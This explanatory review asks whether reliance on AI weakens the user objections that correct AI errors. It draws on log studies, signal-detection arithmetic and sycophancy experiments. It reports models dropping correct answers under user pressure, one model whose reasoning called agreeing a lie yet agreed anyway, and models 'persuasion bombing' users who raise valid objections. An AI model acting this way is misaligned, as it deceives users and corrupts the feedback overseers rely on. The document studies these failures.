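# Does reliance on AI weaken the user pushback that corrects its errors?

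## The claim and the steps it depends on

User pushback is a message in which a person doubts, disputes or rejects what an AI system has told them. People who use chatbots such as ChatGPT for sums, code, letters and advice sometimes spot a mistake and object. An objection can change the answer in that conversation, and it can also become data that a company uses to train later models. Several researchers suspect that heavy use weakens this check because people who hand more of their thinking to AI may lose the attention or skill needed to object. More errors would then pass into their work and into training. Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi (2026) come closest to stating the whole claim in *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop*. Writing about AI agents, which carry out long series of steps on a user's behalf, they argue that "oversight degrades the overseer", an idea they trace to Lisanne Bainbridge's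 1983 argument about automation.

Suppose a shop owner gives a chatbot a year of sales and asks for a short program that strips the 20 percent sales tax out of prices that include it. The program takes 20 percent off each price. An item sold at 120 comes out at 96, and the right figure is 100, because 100 plus a fifth of 100 makes 120. Nothing crashes and the table looks tidy. The owner might add 20 percent back to 96, get 115.20, and write "this can't be right". Or the owner might copy the column into a tax return. (The best current models would seldom trip on a sum this simple. It stands in for the same kind of slip deep inside a longer job.)

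The owner who asks a chatbot for the program is engaging in cognitive offloading, which means using an outside aid to do mental work one would otherwise do oneself. Risko and Gilbert's *Cognitive Offloading* (2016) gives everyday examples, such as setting a phone reminder or tilting one's head to look at a rotated picture. According to *Not all cognitive offloading is equal*, search engines take over memory and calculators take over computation, while generative AI can also take over reasoning and evaluation. Evaluation matters most here because a person has to evaluate an answer before objecting to it. But offloading is not necessarily harmful, since an owner who is spared an afternoon of arithmetic has more time to check the result.

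Automation complacency means checking an automated system less than one could because it usually works. For example, the owner does not test this program because the last fifty ran fine. Automation bias means accepting the system's advice over other evidence, including when the advice is wrong. *What is Wrong With Automation Bias?* (Jovchevski, Buijsman and Neerincx, 2026) calls the bias weak when a person never consults contrary evidence within easy reach, and strong when the person knows the evidence and follows the machine anyway. Suppose last year's accounts, which the owner did by hand, list the same item at 100 before tax. An owner who never opens those accounts shows weak bias, while one who reads the 100 and still files 96 shows strong bias. Complacency and weak bias are similar, and *Complacency and bias in human use of automation* (Parasuraman and Manzey, 2010) treats complacency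 and automation bias in general as overlapping phenomena in which attention is central.

### From the error to the next model

For the owner's objection to do all the good it could, six things have to happen:

1. The AI makes an error.
2. The user notices it.
3. The user says so.
4. The model's next answer is better.
5. The objection reaches the training data.
6. Training on it makes later models better.

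Noticing an error and pointing it out fail for different reasons. *Keeping an Eye on AI* (Gaube, Langer and colleagues, 2026) divides human oversight into monitoring and intervening, each with its own preconditions. To monitor well, a person must have access to the information that reveals a problem, detect it, and interpret it correctly. To intervene, the person must be able and willing to act, and a workable action must be available. An owner who sees the 96 and corrects the column by hand has monitored well. The tax return comes out right, but the conversation contains no trace of the error for anyone to learn from.

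Gaube and colleagues also define oversight as a deliberate activity that an organisation assigns to particular people and trains them for, and nobody assigned the shop owner such a role. Chatbot companies do ask users to check important answers, and as Mitchell and colleagues observe, this blurs the distinction between user and overseer. But most pushback is a by-product of people trying to get their own work right.

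The chain's overall effect depends on the product of its steps. If the owner notices three quarters of the chatbot's errors and speaks up about four fifths of those, the owner objects to 60 percent of the errors (0.75 × 0.8). If the model then repairs two thirds of what the owner objects to, 40 percent of the errors are corrected by the end of the conversation. If noticing falls by half and the other steps stay the same, repairs also fall by half, to 20 percent, and so does everything downstream. When a later step rarely happens, changes to earlier steps matter little. For example, if the company uses no objections for training, noticing more errors does nothing for later models. The last two steps don't strictly need the fourth, because an exchange may be useful training data even if the model answers the objection badly.

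How an objection could reach a later model depends on how companies train chat models. Lambert (2025) describes three basic steps in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*. Developers first train a language model to follow requests. They then collect people's preferences between answers and use these to train a reward model, which gives each new answer a score, called a reward signal, based on how much people would probably like it. Finally, they adjust the chat model to make high-scoring answers more likely.

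Lambert stresses that this is now one part of a larger process, alongside training on model answers and on tasks with checkable results. A program that strips sales tax has a checkable result, so a company could train away that error without any user feedback. Human reactions matter more for tasks with no answer key. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) describes a mix of reward signals covering correctness, helpfulness, safety and whether users like the answer, and the company has at least once added ChatGPT's thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. A user who writes "This can't be right" is expressing dissatisfaction without giving a rating, and someone has to find and interpret this implicit feedback before it can be used in training. If worn-out users approve bad answers, their mistakes will enter the training signal, a feedback loop that worries Mitchell and colleagues.

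### Three ways the chain can weaken

The owner may stop checking out of complacency, which leaves the skill intact. In *Does using artificial intelligence assistance accelerate skill decay and hinder skill development*, Macnamara, Berber and colleagues (2024) distinguish complacency from any change in ability because complacency and automation bias disappear when the automation is removed. So if complacency is the problem, the owner who missed the error on a busy Friday should catch it when something prompts a second look at the column, and should do the sum correctly if the chatbot is down. The remedy is to restore attention. Software could make the user pause before accepting an answer, or an employer could plant known errors in the output to see who catches them, as Mitchell and colleagues propose.

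The owner may also check the answer but no longer be able to tell that it is wrong. Skill decay, also called deskilling, is the loss of an ability through lack of practice. An apprentice in the shop who has only ever done the books with a chatbot never acquired the skill, because AI did the work that would have taught it. *Rethinking AI in clinical decision support* uses the medical term "never-skilling" for this and adds a less familiar risk, "mis-skilling", in which people learn a skill incorrectly from wrong AI output. An apprentice who has learned from the chatbot to remove a 20 percent tax by subtracting 20 percent will miss the error, and may object when a better model gives the correct answer of 100.

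If the cause is a lost or missing skill, users should still have trouble with the chatbot switched off, and telling them to look harder should do little. Heavy and light users who are otherwise alike should also differ. Macnamara and colleagues point out that the problem may go unnoticed. A surgeon who works with an AI assistant keeps performing successful operations and so has no reason to suspect that the unaided skill has slipped, and a learner with AI help may outperform classmates until the help is removed. The remedy is practice without the AI. The owner may need a refresher. The apprentice has to learn the skill for the first time, which takes longer, and has no earlier ability that would reveal the gap.

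Some errors are too hard for anyone to see. Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues (2026) argue this in *Automated alignment is harder than you think* about AI systems that do safety research, where many tasks have no clear standard of success and human judgement errs systematically. They argue that training a system for human approval concentrates its remaining mistakes among those that reviewers are least likely to catch. AI systems may also make mistakes unlike any human error, and some of their arguments may be beyond human evaluation. In that case, an attentive expert who has never used a chatbot will miss the error just as a heavy user would, and neither rest nor practice will help.

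Scalable oversight might help. The term covers methods meant to let people supervise AI on tasks they could not judge unaided. Bowman, Hyun and colleagues (2022), in *Measuring Progress on Scalable Oversight for Large Language Models*, define the problem as supervising systems that may outperform us on most of the skills a task calls for. One proposal has AI systems argue opposite sides of a question before a human judge, and another breaks a hard judgement into parts that people can check. *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (2026) reports no documented case of a leading AI company using such protocols in production.

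Strictly speaking, reliance on AI explains only complacency and the loss or absence of skill. Errors that nobody can detect would weaken pushback even among people who never relied on AI. This distinction isn't fixed, though, because whether an error is too hard to detect depends on who is looking. A generation that never kept books may miss a mistake that a practised bookkeeper finds in seconds.

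### Fewer objections and worse objections

Two rates describe how accurately a user objects to AI answers. The hit rate is the share of wrong answers the user objects to, and the false-objection rate is the share of right answers the user objects to. Both come from signal detection theory, a statistical account of telling signals from noise. In *Effective Human Oversight of AI-Based Systems*, Langer, Baum and Schlicker (2024) apply this theory to people who check AI. They distinguish sensitivity, which is how well a person can detect errors, from response bias, which is how readily the person reports an error given some evidence of one. A user who objects to every answer has a perfect hit rate but no sensitivity, because they object to right answers as often as wrong ones.

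If *e* is the share of answers that are wrong, *H* is the hit rate and *F* is the false-objection rate, then the share of all objections that are right is *eH* / (*eH* + (1 − *e*)*F*). The table shows this calculation for 1,000 answers, using invented figures.

| Situation | Wrong answers | Hit rate | False-objection rate | Objections | Share of objections that are right | Wrong answers with no objection |
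|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting point | 200 | 60% | 5% | 160 | 75% | 80 |
| User reads only half the answers | 200 | 30% | 2.5% | 80 | 75% | 140 |
| User judges less well | 200 | 40% | 10% | 160 | 50% | 120 |
| Errors become harder to see | 200 | 10% | 5% | 60 | 33% | 180 |
| AI makes half as many errors | 100 | 60% | 5% | 105 | 57% | 40 |

If a user reads only half the answers, they send half as many objections, but three in four are still right. If their judgment gets worse instead, they send as many objections as before, but half are mistaken. Counting objections would therefore detect the drop in reading but not the decline in judgment.

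Both losses are bad for the user, because more errors get through, but they affect training quite differently. If a million people meet the same error, a hit rate of one percent still produces 10,000 objections, and more might add little for the company. Collecting more objections doesn't help if users no longer distinguish right answers from wrong ones, especially when many of them share a misconception. When the hit rate equals the false-objection rate, an objection carries no information about whether the answer was wrong.

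An owner who skips half the answers can look like a poorer judge even though their skill is unchanged. If a researcher pools the read and unread answers, the standard measure of sensitivity, *d′*, drops from about 1.9 to about 1.4 on the table's figures. The researcher would have to get the owner to read every answer to find that the skill was still there.

The table's last row complicates the whole claim. When the AI makes half as many errors, objections fall by a third and a smaller share of them are right, even though the user has not changed. A sensible user might also object less readily when errors are rarer. *The Responsibility Quantification (ResQu) Model of Human Interaction with Automation* (2018) shows how to calculate the best threshold for acting from how common the target is, how well the person can detect it, and the benefits and harms of each outcome. If a missed error and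 a needless objection are equally harmful, a user facing one wrong answer in five should object once the evidence favours an error by more than four to one. At one wrong answer in ten, the threshold rises to nine to one. The higher threshold lowers the hit rate too, even though the user is responding sensibly to a more accurate AI. Mitchell and colleagues suggest that organisations track whether people disagree with an AI agent less over time, as a possible sign of growing acquiescence. To interpret such a decline correctly, an organisation also has to know, from a source other than the users, how many of the answers were wrong.

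## How often users object, and how often they are right

Researchers have used logs of real conversations to make many estimates of how often users object to what an AI system tells them. Few have tried to work out which of the answers were wrong, so estimates of hit rates and false-objection rates are scarce and rough.

### How often people object

Programmers who work with coding agents often object. Baumann, Padmakumar and colleagues (2026), in *SWE-chat*, collected almost 18,000 sessions from open-source developers who had agreed to publish their logs. An AI model read the developers' messages in context and classified each one as a correction, a rejection, a report that something had failed, or none of these. Developers pushed back after about 46 percent of prompts, or 50 percent counting the times they stopped the agent mid-task.

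People who ask for personal advice object less than developers do. Anthropic studied such conversations in a sample of a million chats with its Claude models from March and April 2026. According to the Indian news site ThePrint, 15 percent of users pushed back on Claude's analysis outright. The gap is probably wider than it looks, because the figure for developers counts single messages, and a whole conversation offers many chances to object. Developers probably object more because they can run the code and see it fail, while advice about a quarrel with a sister can't be tested as quickly.

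The way researchers count also matters. Lv, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *PersonaForge*, examined 16,000 sessions with AI agents, a quarter of them from SWE-chat. They found an explicit correction in 38.7 percent of the sessions with more than one user message, and in 2.0 percent of the rest. But the longer sessions averaged about 26 user messages, and one correction anywhere was enough for a session to count. Lv and colleagues also found corrections by searching for words such as "wrong", "error", "fix" and "try again". A developer who writes "now fix the login page" would count as correcting the agent, and one who writes "hm, are you sure?" would not. (The 2.0 percent is puzzling, since by their stated rule only messages after the first can count, and these sessions had no second message.)

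Baumann and colleagues found no sign that developers object less when they delegate more. Developers pushed back about equally often whether the agent wrote all, some or none of the code they kept. Yet the code that agents wrote almost alone introduced 0.47 security flaws per thousand lines, against 0.12 for code that people wrote themselves. Developers may have kept objecting to faults they could see while more of the hidden ones got through. The comparison can't settle this, because developers choose which projects to hand over, and those projects may differ in other ways. Developers also kept a larger share of the agent's lines when it wrote everything (65 percent, against 56 percent when they shared the work). Baumann and colleagues point out that this could mean better code or less scrutiny.

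Users can also object less because the agent is better. In *SWE-Together* (2026), an AI model plays the developer in tasks built from real coding sessions. This simulated developer corrected strong agents much less often than weak ones. It is less clear how far real people behave like this, since at least some simulated users follow the AI's errors much more closely than people do.

### Whether the objections are right

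That difference comes from *Do Simulated Users Push Back Like Real Users?* (Huang, 2026), which also offers rare estimates of how pushback varies with whether the AI was right. The conversations come from WildChat, a public collection of chats that people shared in exchange for free access to OpenAI's GPT models. Huang looked for moments when a user had stated a view and the assistant then clearly disputed or endorsed it. In one, the user argued that nothing ever falls into a black hole, as seen from outside, because the fall takes forever and the hole evaporates first. The assistant agreed that an outside observer never sees an object cross the edge.

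AI models did most of the sorting:

1. A program ranked the assistant's replies by their wording, and Huang took the likeliest disputes from the top 0.6 percent. A second ranking, with a GPT model as a filter, supplied the likely endorsements.
2. Claude Sonnet 5.5 decided whether each reply really disputed or endorsed the user's view, without seeing what the user wrote next.
3. GPT-6.1 Sol, an OpenAI model, read the user's next message on its own and decided whether it was pushback. Insisting on one's original view counted.
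4. An AI judge, mainly Sol again, rated whether the assistant's position was correct.

This left 1,777 cases in which the user replied, from conversations between April 2023 and July 2025. Users pushed back after 20.5 percent of disputes and 8.2 percent of endorsements. Whether the assistant was right to contradict the user made surprisingly little difference. Users objected to 19.3 percent of disputes where Sol rated the assistant correct and 23.8 percent where Sol rated it incorrect. The 95 percent intervals overlap (roughly 16 to 23 percent and 18 to 30 percent), so the data are compatible with no difference.

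Claude Opus 5.5 then rated a smaller set of disputes, and the gap grew. Users objected to 13.8 percent of the disputes that Opus rated correct (about 11 of 80) and 26.6 percent of those it rated incorrect (about 17 of 64). With counts this small, the gap would change noticeably if a few users had responded differently. Sol and Opus agreed only moderately about which disputes were correct, scoring 0.52 on a scale where 0 is chance agreement and 1 is perfect agreement.

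When Huang tested Sol on a public set of disagreements, it found only about 45 percent of them, so it probably misses many objections in WildChat too. If it misses them equally often after right and wrong answers, the objection rates for both are too low, but the ratio between them is still accurate. Errors in labeling answers as right or wrong matter more, because they mix the two groups and tend to pull their objection rates together. People may therefore be better at picking out errors than the figures suggest.

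A reader who knew enough could apparently have caught more of the errors in these conversations than the users did. Huang had another OpenAI model, GPT-6 Luna, read each conversation and write the user's next message. Luna objected to 21 percent of the disputes that Sol rated correct and 49 percent of those it rated incorrect. In the black hole conversation, the real user repeated the argument, while Luna argued against the view it was supposed to hold. But Luna and Sol belong to the same family of models and probably share some false beliefs, which would make Luna look better than it is.

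### How much one objection tells

Suppose 20 percent of an assistant's answers are wrong, and take Huang's rates after disputes as the shares of wrong and right answers that users object to. Out of 1,000 answers, 200 are wrong and 800 are right. On Sol's ratings, users object to about 48 of the wrong answers (23.8 percent) and about 154 of the right ones (19.3 percent). Of these 202 objections, 24 percent concern a wrong answer, so an objection raises the chance of an error from 20 to 24 percent. On Opus's ratings, users object to about 53 wrong answers and 110 right ones, so an objection raises the chance of an error to 33 percent.

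This is Bayes' rule, the standard way to revise a probability using new evidence. The table applies it to three pairs of Huang's rates, each time starting from a 20 percent chance of error.

| What the assistant did | Who rated correctness | Users who object when it is right | Users who object when it is wrong | Chance of error after an objection | Chance of error after a reply with no objection |
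|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Disputed the user's view | Sol | 19.3% | 23.8% | 24% | 19% |
| Disputed the user's view | Opus | 13.8% | 26.6% | 33% | 18% |
| Endorsed the user's view | Sol | 7.2% | 12.2% | 30% | 19% |

How strongly an objection suggests an error depends on how much more often users object to wrong replies than to correct ones. An objection multiplies the odds of an error by 1.23 on Sol's ratings of disputes and by 1.93 on Opus's. If the odds of an error start at one to four, seven users would have to object independently to make an error more likely than not on Sol's ratings, and three on Opus's. The absence of an objection is even weaker evidence, because most users stay quiet whether the reply is right or wrong.

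On these figures, a company that treated every objection as proof of an error would be wrong at least two-thirds of the time. But the figures come from an unusual situation, and there are several reasons to doubt that they apply to ordinary factual answers.

Huang's users had already committed to a view. Someone who asks for the boiling point of acetone has no view to defend, so they have less reason to reject a correct answer, and an objection from them would be stronger evidence of an error. But they may also not know the right figure, which would make wrong answers harder to catch. A shop owner who has last year's accounts is better placed to catch a wrong answer, because the accounts are evidence that doesn't depend on anyone's opinion.

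The sample also consists of unusually blunt disputes. When Huang took 50 disputes at random, only 8 to 10 percent drew pushback, with an interval from about 2 to 22 percent. A lower overall rate would not by itself change the calculation, but people may judge milder disputes more or less accurately. Many of the disputes were also rated "incorrect" because the assistant had refused a request or raised an objection without good reason, not because it had said something false. Users may be better or worse at recognising that than at spotting a wrong date.

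A small check of factual answers suggests that catching errors depends heavily on what the user knows. For *What Do People Actually Want From AI?*, Sepúlveda Coelho and Hale (2026) read 50 randomly chosen conversations from PRISM, a dataset in which people from many countries talked with language models and chose between their answers. Only 12 responses made factual claims, and 9 of those contained at least one error. Most of the errors were plausible, such as slightly wrong numbers or invented book titles credited to real authors. Users did not always notice the errors, and twice they picked the answer with the most mistakes.

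One user in the sample, an expert on Italian comics, kept testing the model until it made something up, and caught it. Another asked whether COVID vaccines were safe and dismissed the correct replies as propaganda. Both would count as pushback in a log. Twelve responses are far too few to estimate how often objections are right, but these two users show why a single rate for everyone could mislead. The comics expert's objections about comics are probably right much more than 24 or 33 percent of the time.

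### What happens after an objection, and when more is at stake

An objection that is probably wrong can still help the person who makes it, if the exchange clears up a misunderstanding. Shao, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Human–AI Collaboration at Scale*, studied 249,834 conversations from the Claude website over two weeks in April and May 2026. To protect privacy, Anthropic ran the analysis with its own tool, which uses AI models to label each conversation, and gave the researchers only totals for groups of conversations.

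The researchers found friction, meaning anything that slowed the user down, in 49.7 percent of conversations. Much of it did not involve a wrong answer. Some arose because users asked for too little detail, and the largest share (42 percent) came from a vague request that the model then misread. Invented facts accounted for 8.3 percent of the friction, or about 4 percent of all conversations.

In 78.7 percent of the conversations with friction, the user took active steps to get past it. That category is much broader than pushback, since it includes pasting in a file the model could not open, rewording the request, and pressing the model to drop a refusal. About two in five conversations contained both friction and an active response, so the share in which the user objected must be smaller.

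The friction was productive in 81.5 percent of conversations where users challenged the model's reasoning and in 76.8 percent of those where they corrected a factual error. Rewording sometimes worked less well, with 40.4 percent of conversations ending unproductively when users reworded a request after removing an image. An AI judge rated friction as productive if it led to clarification, deeper understanding or a better output, which did not require checking the final answer against the truth. Models sometimes drop a correct answer to agree with the user, and the judge might still rate such a conversation as productive. Users may also be more likely to challenge a model's reasoning when they know the subject, in which case their knowledge would explain part of the success.

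Shao and colleagues found that users checked AI output more carefully as the stakes rose, but only up to a point. They sorted tasks into four levels, from throwaway notes to irreversible or very consequential work such as a compliance filing, and gave each conversation one label for how the user mainly treated the output. The share of users who accepted the output as it was fell from 21 percent at the lowest level to 13 percent at the highest. The share who reworked it rose from 46 percent at the lowest level to 60 percent at the third, then dropped to 52 percent at the highest. Criticism with requests for specific changes was most common at the second level, at 18 percent. The share who mainly asked the model for an explanation rose from 11 percent at the third level to 21 percent at the highest.

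Shao and colleagues interpret this last change in two ways. When presenting it, they say these users scrutinise the output most closely before relying on it, but in their conclusions they warn that oversight may weaken where it matters most. The data are consistent with both interpretations, because a person who asks why a clause is in a contract may be testing it or getting comfortable with it. There is also little evidence that the labels are accurate. For each kind of label, the team compared the AI's choices with human ones on ten WildChat conversations. The two agreed 56 percent of the time at first, and the team revised the instructions until the AI's choices matched the human ones on all ten. Because the team used those same conversations to revise the instructions, the final agreement is weak evidence of accuracy on the other 249,834.

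A finished-looking product may discourage checking too. For its *AI Fluency Index*, Anthropic (2026) studied 9,830 multi-turn conversations from one week in January and recorded which of 11 good habits users showed. About one conversation in eight produced an artifact, such as a document, a program or an interactive tool. In these, users were 14.7 percentage points more likely to clarify their goal and 14.5 points more likely to specify a format than in the other conversations. But they were 3.7 points less likely to check facts, 3.1 points less likely to question the model's reasoning and 5.2 points less likely to point out missing context.

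Anthropic considers three possible explanations. People may treat work that looks finished as finished, which is the only one of the three that would count as automation complacency. Facts may matter less in these tasks, as when someone designs the screen of an app. Or users may test the product elsewhere, by running the code or showing a draft to a colleague. The conversations alone are not enough to distinguish these explanations, and the differences are modest in any case.

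### What users do outside the conversation

Every study of this kind has trouble detecting checks that users make outside the chat, like the shop owner's correction by hand. SWE-chat gives a rare view of this silent rejection, because the software that recorded the sessions also tracked which lines of code the developers kept. In the sessions where agents contributed code, developers discarded about 30 percent of what the agents wrote. Not every discarded line was a mistake (some were probably experiments), but a researcher who read only the messages would miss much of this rejection.

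Other users leave without objecting. *Invisible Failures in Human-AI Interactions* (Potts and Sudhof, 2026) used Claude Opus 4.6 to label 100,000 English conversations from WildChat. It found some kind of failure in 63 percent of them, and in 79 percent of those failures the user gave no open sign that anything was wrong. The most common pattern was an abrupt end to the conversation. A user who left this way may have spotted the error and turned to a search engine, or missed it and copied it into an essay. In another common pattern, the AI gave a wrong answer with complete confidence and the user accepted it.

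The 79 percent figure is the share of failures without an open sign, which is different from the share of errors that users miss. "Failure" here includes plausible answers to a question the user didn't mean to ask. Also, 63 percent of the conversations contained only one user message, so those users had no later message in which to object. Among longer conversations, the share of failures without an open sign fell to 50 percent.

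Potts and Sudhof also gave 2,000 of the old one-message requests to newer models. Failures fell from 41.7 percent to under 10 percent, and most of those left were still invisible. The drop is informative, but the design almost guaranteed the second result, since no users were there to react to the new answers.

Huang's rates are also affected by people who leave, because they cover only users who replied. In a random subset of 300 cases that included users who left and counted them as not objecting, pushback fell to 14.0 percent after disputes and 6.7 percent after endorsements. Users left somewhat more often after a dispute. The remaining users would look less discerning than the whole group if most of those who left knew the assistant was wrong and saw no point in arguing, but more discerning if most had accepted the correction and had nothing to add.

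Errors that nobody notices are even harder to count. Sepúlveda Coelho and Hale allowed up to 30 minutes to check each factual claim, and no one can do that for a million conversations. Large studies therefore rely on AI judges, and if both the user and the judge miss an error, the study records a correct answer that drew no objection. A hit rate from such data covers only the errors the judge found, and is probably too high if users and judges tend to miss the same ones.

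WildChat is also poorly suited to studying the effect of reliance. Testing whether someone objects less after a year of heavy use requires identifying the same person throughout that year. WildChat identifies people only by a scrambled version of their internet address and their rough location, so *Adopt ≠ Adapt* (2026) urges caution with any result about individual users. The paper's other source, Microsoft's Bing Copilot, identifies people much more reliably through logins and cookies, but those conversations are not public.

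## What a model does when a user objects

A model can wrongly give in to a user's objection or wrongly reject it. Suppose a chatbot correctly tells the shop owner that an item sold at 120 cost 100 before tax. The owner insists on 96, and the chatbot apologises and agrees. This is sycophancy, a model's tendency to agree with or please the user at the expense of accuracy. Many researchers trace it to training on human ratings. In the opposite failure, the chatbot answers 96 and defends it when the owner objects.

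*Are You Sure You're Sure?* (2026) recounts an early experiment from 2023 in which asking only "are you sure?" made ten models change 46 percent of their answers on average. That figure alone doesn't show how much harm the question did, because it includes both corrections and right answers that the models dropped. In most of the larger tests from 2026, the simulated users are nearly always wrong, so those tests measure only whether models drop right answers.

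### When the objection is wrong

Alnasser, Çetinkaya and colleagues (2026), in *How AI Models Manage Epistemic Authority*, put 210 questions of fact, explanation and advice to 14 models and challenged every answer with a scripted objection. The six types of objection disputed the fact itself, the evidence for it, the model's competence, its agreement with established knowledge, its right to give advice, or the safety of the advice. Each type had a mild, a medium and a strong wording, so an objection to a fact ranged from "I don't think that's quite right" to "That's completely false". Not every type suits every question, so the study used 2,310 scenarios and collected 32,340 replies.

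The models kept their original claim in 65 percent of replies, softened it in 18 percent, dropped it in 15 percent and replaced it in under 2 percent. GPT-5.2 dropped its claim in 0.8 percent of replies, while a small DeepSeek model did so in 40 percent. Models kept their advice more often than usual when the user questioned the evidence for it, and less often when the user said it wasn't the model's place to give it. An AI judge sorted the replies, and it was more reliable at identifying whether a model had kept or dropped a claim than whether it had softened one.

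The tone of a reply was a poor guide to whether the model had changed its claim. Models apologised in about a third of replies, and in 59 percent of those they kept the claim. Such replies can mislead a user whose objection is mistaken. According to *Pushback in a Haystack* (2026), models that resist a false claim tend to do so indirectly and with some agreement, and an experiment with 300 people suggests that this may leave the misconception in place. An owner who reads "you're right to question this" may not take in the figure of 100 in the same reply.

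Alnasser and colleagues estimate that about 96 percent of the models' first answers to the factual questions were correct. Their results for those questions therefore show how models treat mistaken objections and provide little evidence about how they treat valid ones.

Newer, more capable models give in less often to scripted pressure. *Conduct Under Pressure* (Parikh, 2026) tested 60 models in nine scenes, each with four user messages that stayed the same whatever the model replied. In one scene, a user who claims to teach maths insists that 5 × 9 is 54 and grows contemptuous. Models gave up their position in 22 percent of runs on the first three scenes and 34 percent on the six later ones. Models that scored higher on a public capability index gave in less often (correlations of −0.64 and −0.69). Capability and release date are so closely correlated that Parikh can't tell which of them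 matters.

Only two of the nine scenes concern facts. In the others, the user wants something the model should refuse to write, such as a fake doctor's note, or wants praise for a bad plan. The differences between companies depend heavily on one scene, in which a nursing student is about to drop out to run an online shop. Models gave in in 83 percent of those runs, mostly by taking back a warning. A model that never changed its answer would get a perfect score on the two factual scenes, because the user is wrong in both.

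Tang, Wei and colleagues (2026), in *SPINE*, found much higher rates when the user wrote a new argument in response to each of the model's replies. Claude Sonnet 5 played this user, who held a false belief and never conceded, for up to 25 turns. A model counted as having collapsed if it stated the false belief as a general truth in its own voice. The test used 100 questions with a false factual assumption and 100 that took a stereotype for granted.

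| Model | False fact, by turn 5 | False fact, by turn 25 | Stereotype, by turn 5 | Stereotype, by turn 25 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 51% | 97% | 41% | 62% |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 50% | 92% | 30% | 55% |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 42% | 74% | 9% | 21% |
| GPT-5.6 Terra | 25% | 65% | 0% | 20% |

In 2 to 8 percent of the questions in the columns for false facts, the model never stated the right answer to begin with. Sonnet also judged the replies, including its own, though a human annotator agreed with it on 88 of 100 sampled turns.

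These results are compatible with Parikh's. When Tang and colleagues gave DeepSeek V4 Pro a fixed script of four follow-ups, it gave in on 20 percent of the false facts, compared with 50 percent after four adaptive follow-ups. Newer models may withstand a user who repeats a demand well but still be vulnerable to one who keeps trying new arguments. Few users are likely to argue for 25 turns, so the figures for turn 5 are probably closer to ordinary use.

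In one conversation, the simulated user insisted that traffic lights detect cars by weight. DeepSeek explained that the sensors detect metal, but gave in at turn 12. In its written reasoning on that turn, it described agreeing as a lie and planned to add a correction, but it left the correction out of its reply. Tang and colleagues found the correct position still present in the reasoning in 50 to 89 percent of the cases they could examine where a model gave in, depending on the model and the type of question. They conclude that the models were choosing to please the user. Emotional appeals worked best, weakening the model's position in 44 percent of turns, compared with 22 percent for plain disagreement.

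### When the objection is right

Fewer experiments cover the opposite failure. MIT Sloan describes a study that logged 4,339 prompts from consultants working with a language model. When they questioned its output, the model cited many statistics to support its first conclusion, and when they pressed further, its language became more emotional. The researchers call this "persuasion bombing". A vigorous defence is useful if the model is right, but it could persuade a user who has found a real error to drop the objection.

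Whether objections help overall depends on how often models correct wrong answers and how often they drop right ones. Lee (2026), in *Room to Reconsider*, measured both by telling four small open models "I don't think that's right. Are you sure?" after every answer to a multiple-choice test. The length of the reply made a large difference. When Qwen3-4B, a small model from Alibaba, could write only 96 tokens (a short paragraph), it corrected 12 percent of its wrong answers and dropped 8 percent of its right ones. With room for 1,024 tokens, it corrected 43 percent and dropped 14 percent, and its accuracy rose by 5.7 percentage points. The objection was the same for every answer and gave no information about which were wrong, so the gain came from the model working through the question again.

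A model can change its answers readily without being good at choosing which ones to change. Sinha (2026), in *SycoBench-600*, found this in seven assistants by offering them both correct and incorrect suggestions. *Easier to Mislead Than to Correct* (2026) reports that when the pressure comes from other AI models instead of a user, peers that are unanimously wrong do more to spoil right answers than peers that are unanimously right do to correct wrong ones.

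### The net effect on accuracy

The two rates combine with how accurately users object. Let *e* be the share of answers that are wrong, *h* the hit rate and *f* the false-objection rate. Let *r* be the chance that a valid objection yields a correction, and *c* the chance that an invalid one makes the model drop a right answer. Then objections change the share of right answers by

*e·h·r* − (1 − *e*)·*f·c*

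The first term counts the wrong answers that objections correct, and the second counts the right answers that objections turn into wrong ones. Lee's experiment is the special case in which the user challenges every answer, so *h* and *f* both equal 1.

Suppose one answer in five is wrong, and take *h* = 0.238 and *f* = 0.193, the rates that Huang estimated for WildChat users whose view the assistant had disputed. The formula becomes 0.0476*r* − 0.1544*c*. Because users object to about three times as many right answers as wrong ones, objections help only if *c* is below about 31 percent of *r*. If a model fixes half of its errors when users point them out, objections help only if it drops no more than about 15 percent of its right answers when users object to them.

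With long replies, Qwen3-4B would almost exactly break even, repairing about 21 answers per 1,000 and spoiling about 21, because its *c* is 31.5 percent of its *r*. It gained accuracy in Lee's experiment because a third of its first answers there were wrong, which left more to repair. With short replies, its *c* is 68 percent of its *r*, and it would lose about seven right answers per 1,000.

In the next table, *r* stays at 50 percent and *c* at 10 percent, both invented values, while the other inputs change. All counts are per 1,000 answers.

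| Situation | Wrong answers repaired | Right answers lost | Net change | Objections help if *c* is below |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting point | 23.8 | 15.4 | +8.4 | 31% of *r* |
| Users object half as often to everything | 11.9 | 7.7 | +4.2 | 31% of *r* |
| Users catch half as many errors, with as many false objections | 11.9 | 15.4 | −3.5 | 15% of *r* |
| The AI makes half as many errors | 11.9 | 17.4 | −5.5 | 14% of *r* |
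| Rates from Huang's second AI judge (*h* = 0.266, *f* = 0.138) | 26.6 | 11.0 | +15.6 | 48% of *r* |

If inattention makes users object less often but just as selectively, the benefit of objecting shrinks in proportion and never becomes a loss. A user who stops reading half the answers loses half the benefit. If users lose skill and object less selectively, their objections could do more harm than good, even if the model responds to them as before, because mistaken objections would still turn right answers wrong while fewer valid ones corrected errors.

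In the row for a more accurate AI, a larger share of objections are to right answers, so the model has to be harder to talk out of them. The more accurate model still ends up with more right answers, because it starts with 100 more per 1,000 and loses only a few.

The last row shows how much the result depends on rates that nobody has measured well. The formula also treats every right answer as equally easy to dislodge. *Anatomy of LLM Sycophancy* (Huang and Zhang, 2026) found that on moral questions, models moved about 40 percentage points more when they were close to undecided. If users tend to doubt the same answers that the model is unsure of, the real *c* will be higher than tests on random questions suggest. Finally, the formula scores the model's last answer, not what the user ends up believing. An owner who was sure of 96 would have believed it anyway, although the chatbot's agreement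 might lead them to enter it in a spreadsheet that other people use.

### Reasons and insistence

A model could keep *r* high and *c* low by weighing the reason a user gives and ignoring how often or how angrily they repeat the objection. If *c* were zero, mistaken objections would do no harm, and it would matter much less whether the user could tell right answers from wrong ones. Someone would still have to object, and to supply the reason when the model can't find the error unaided.

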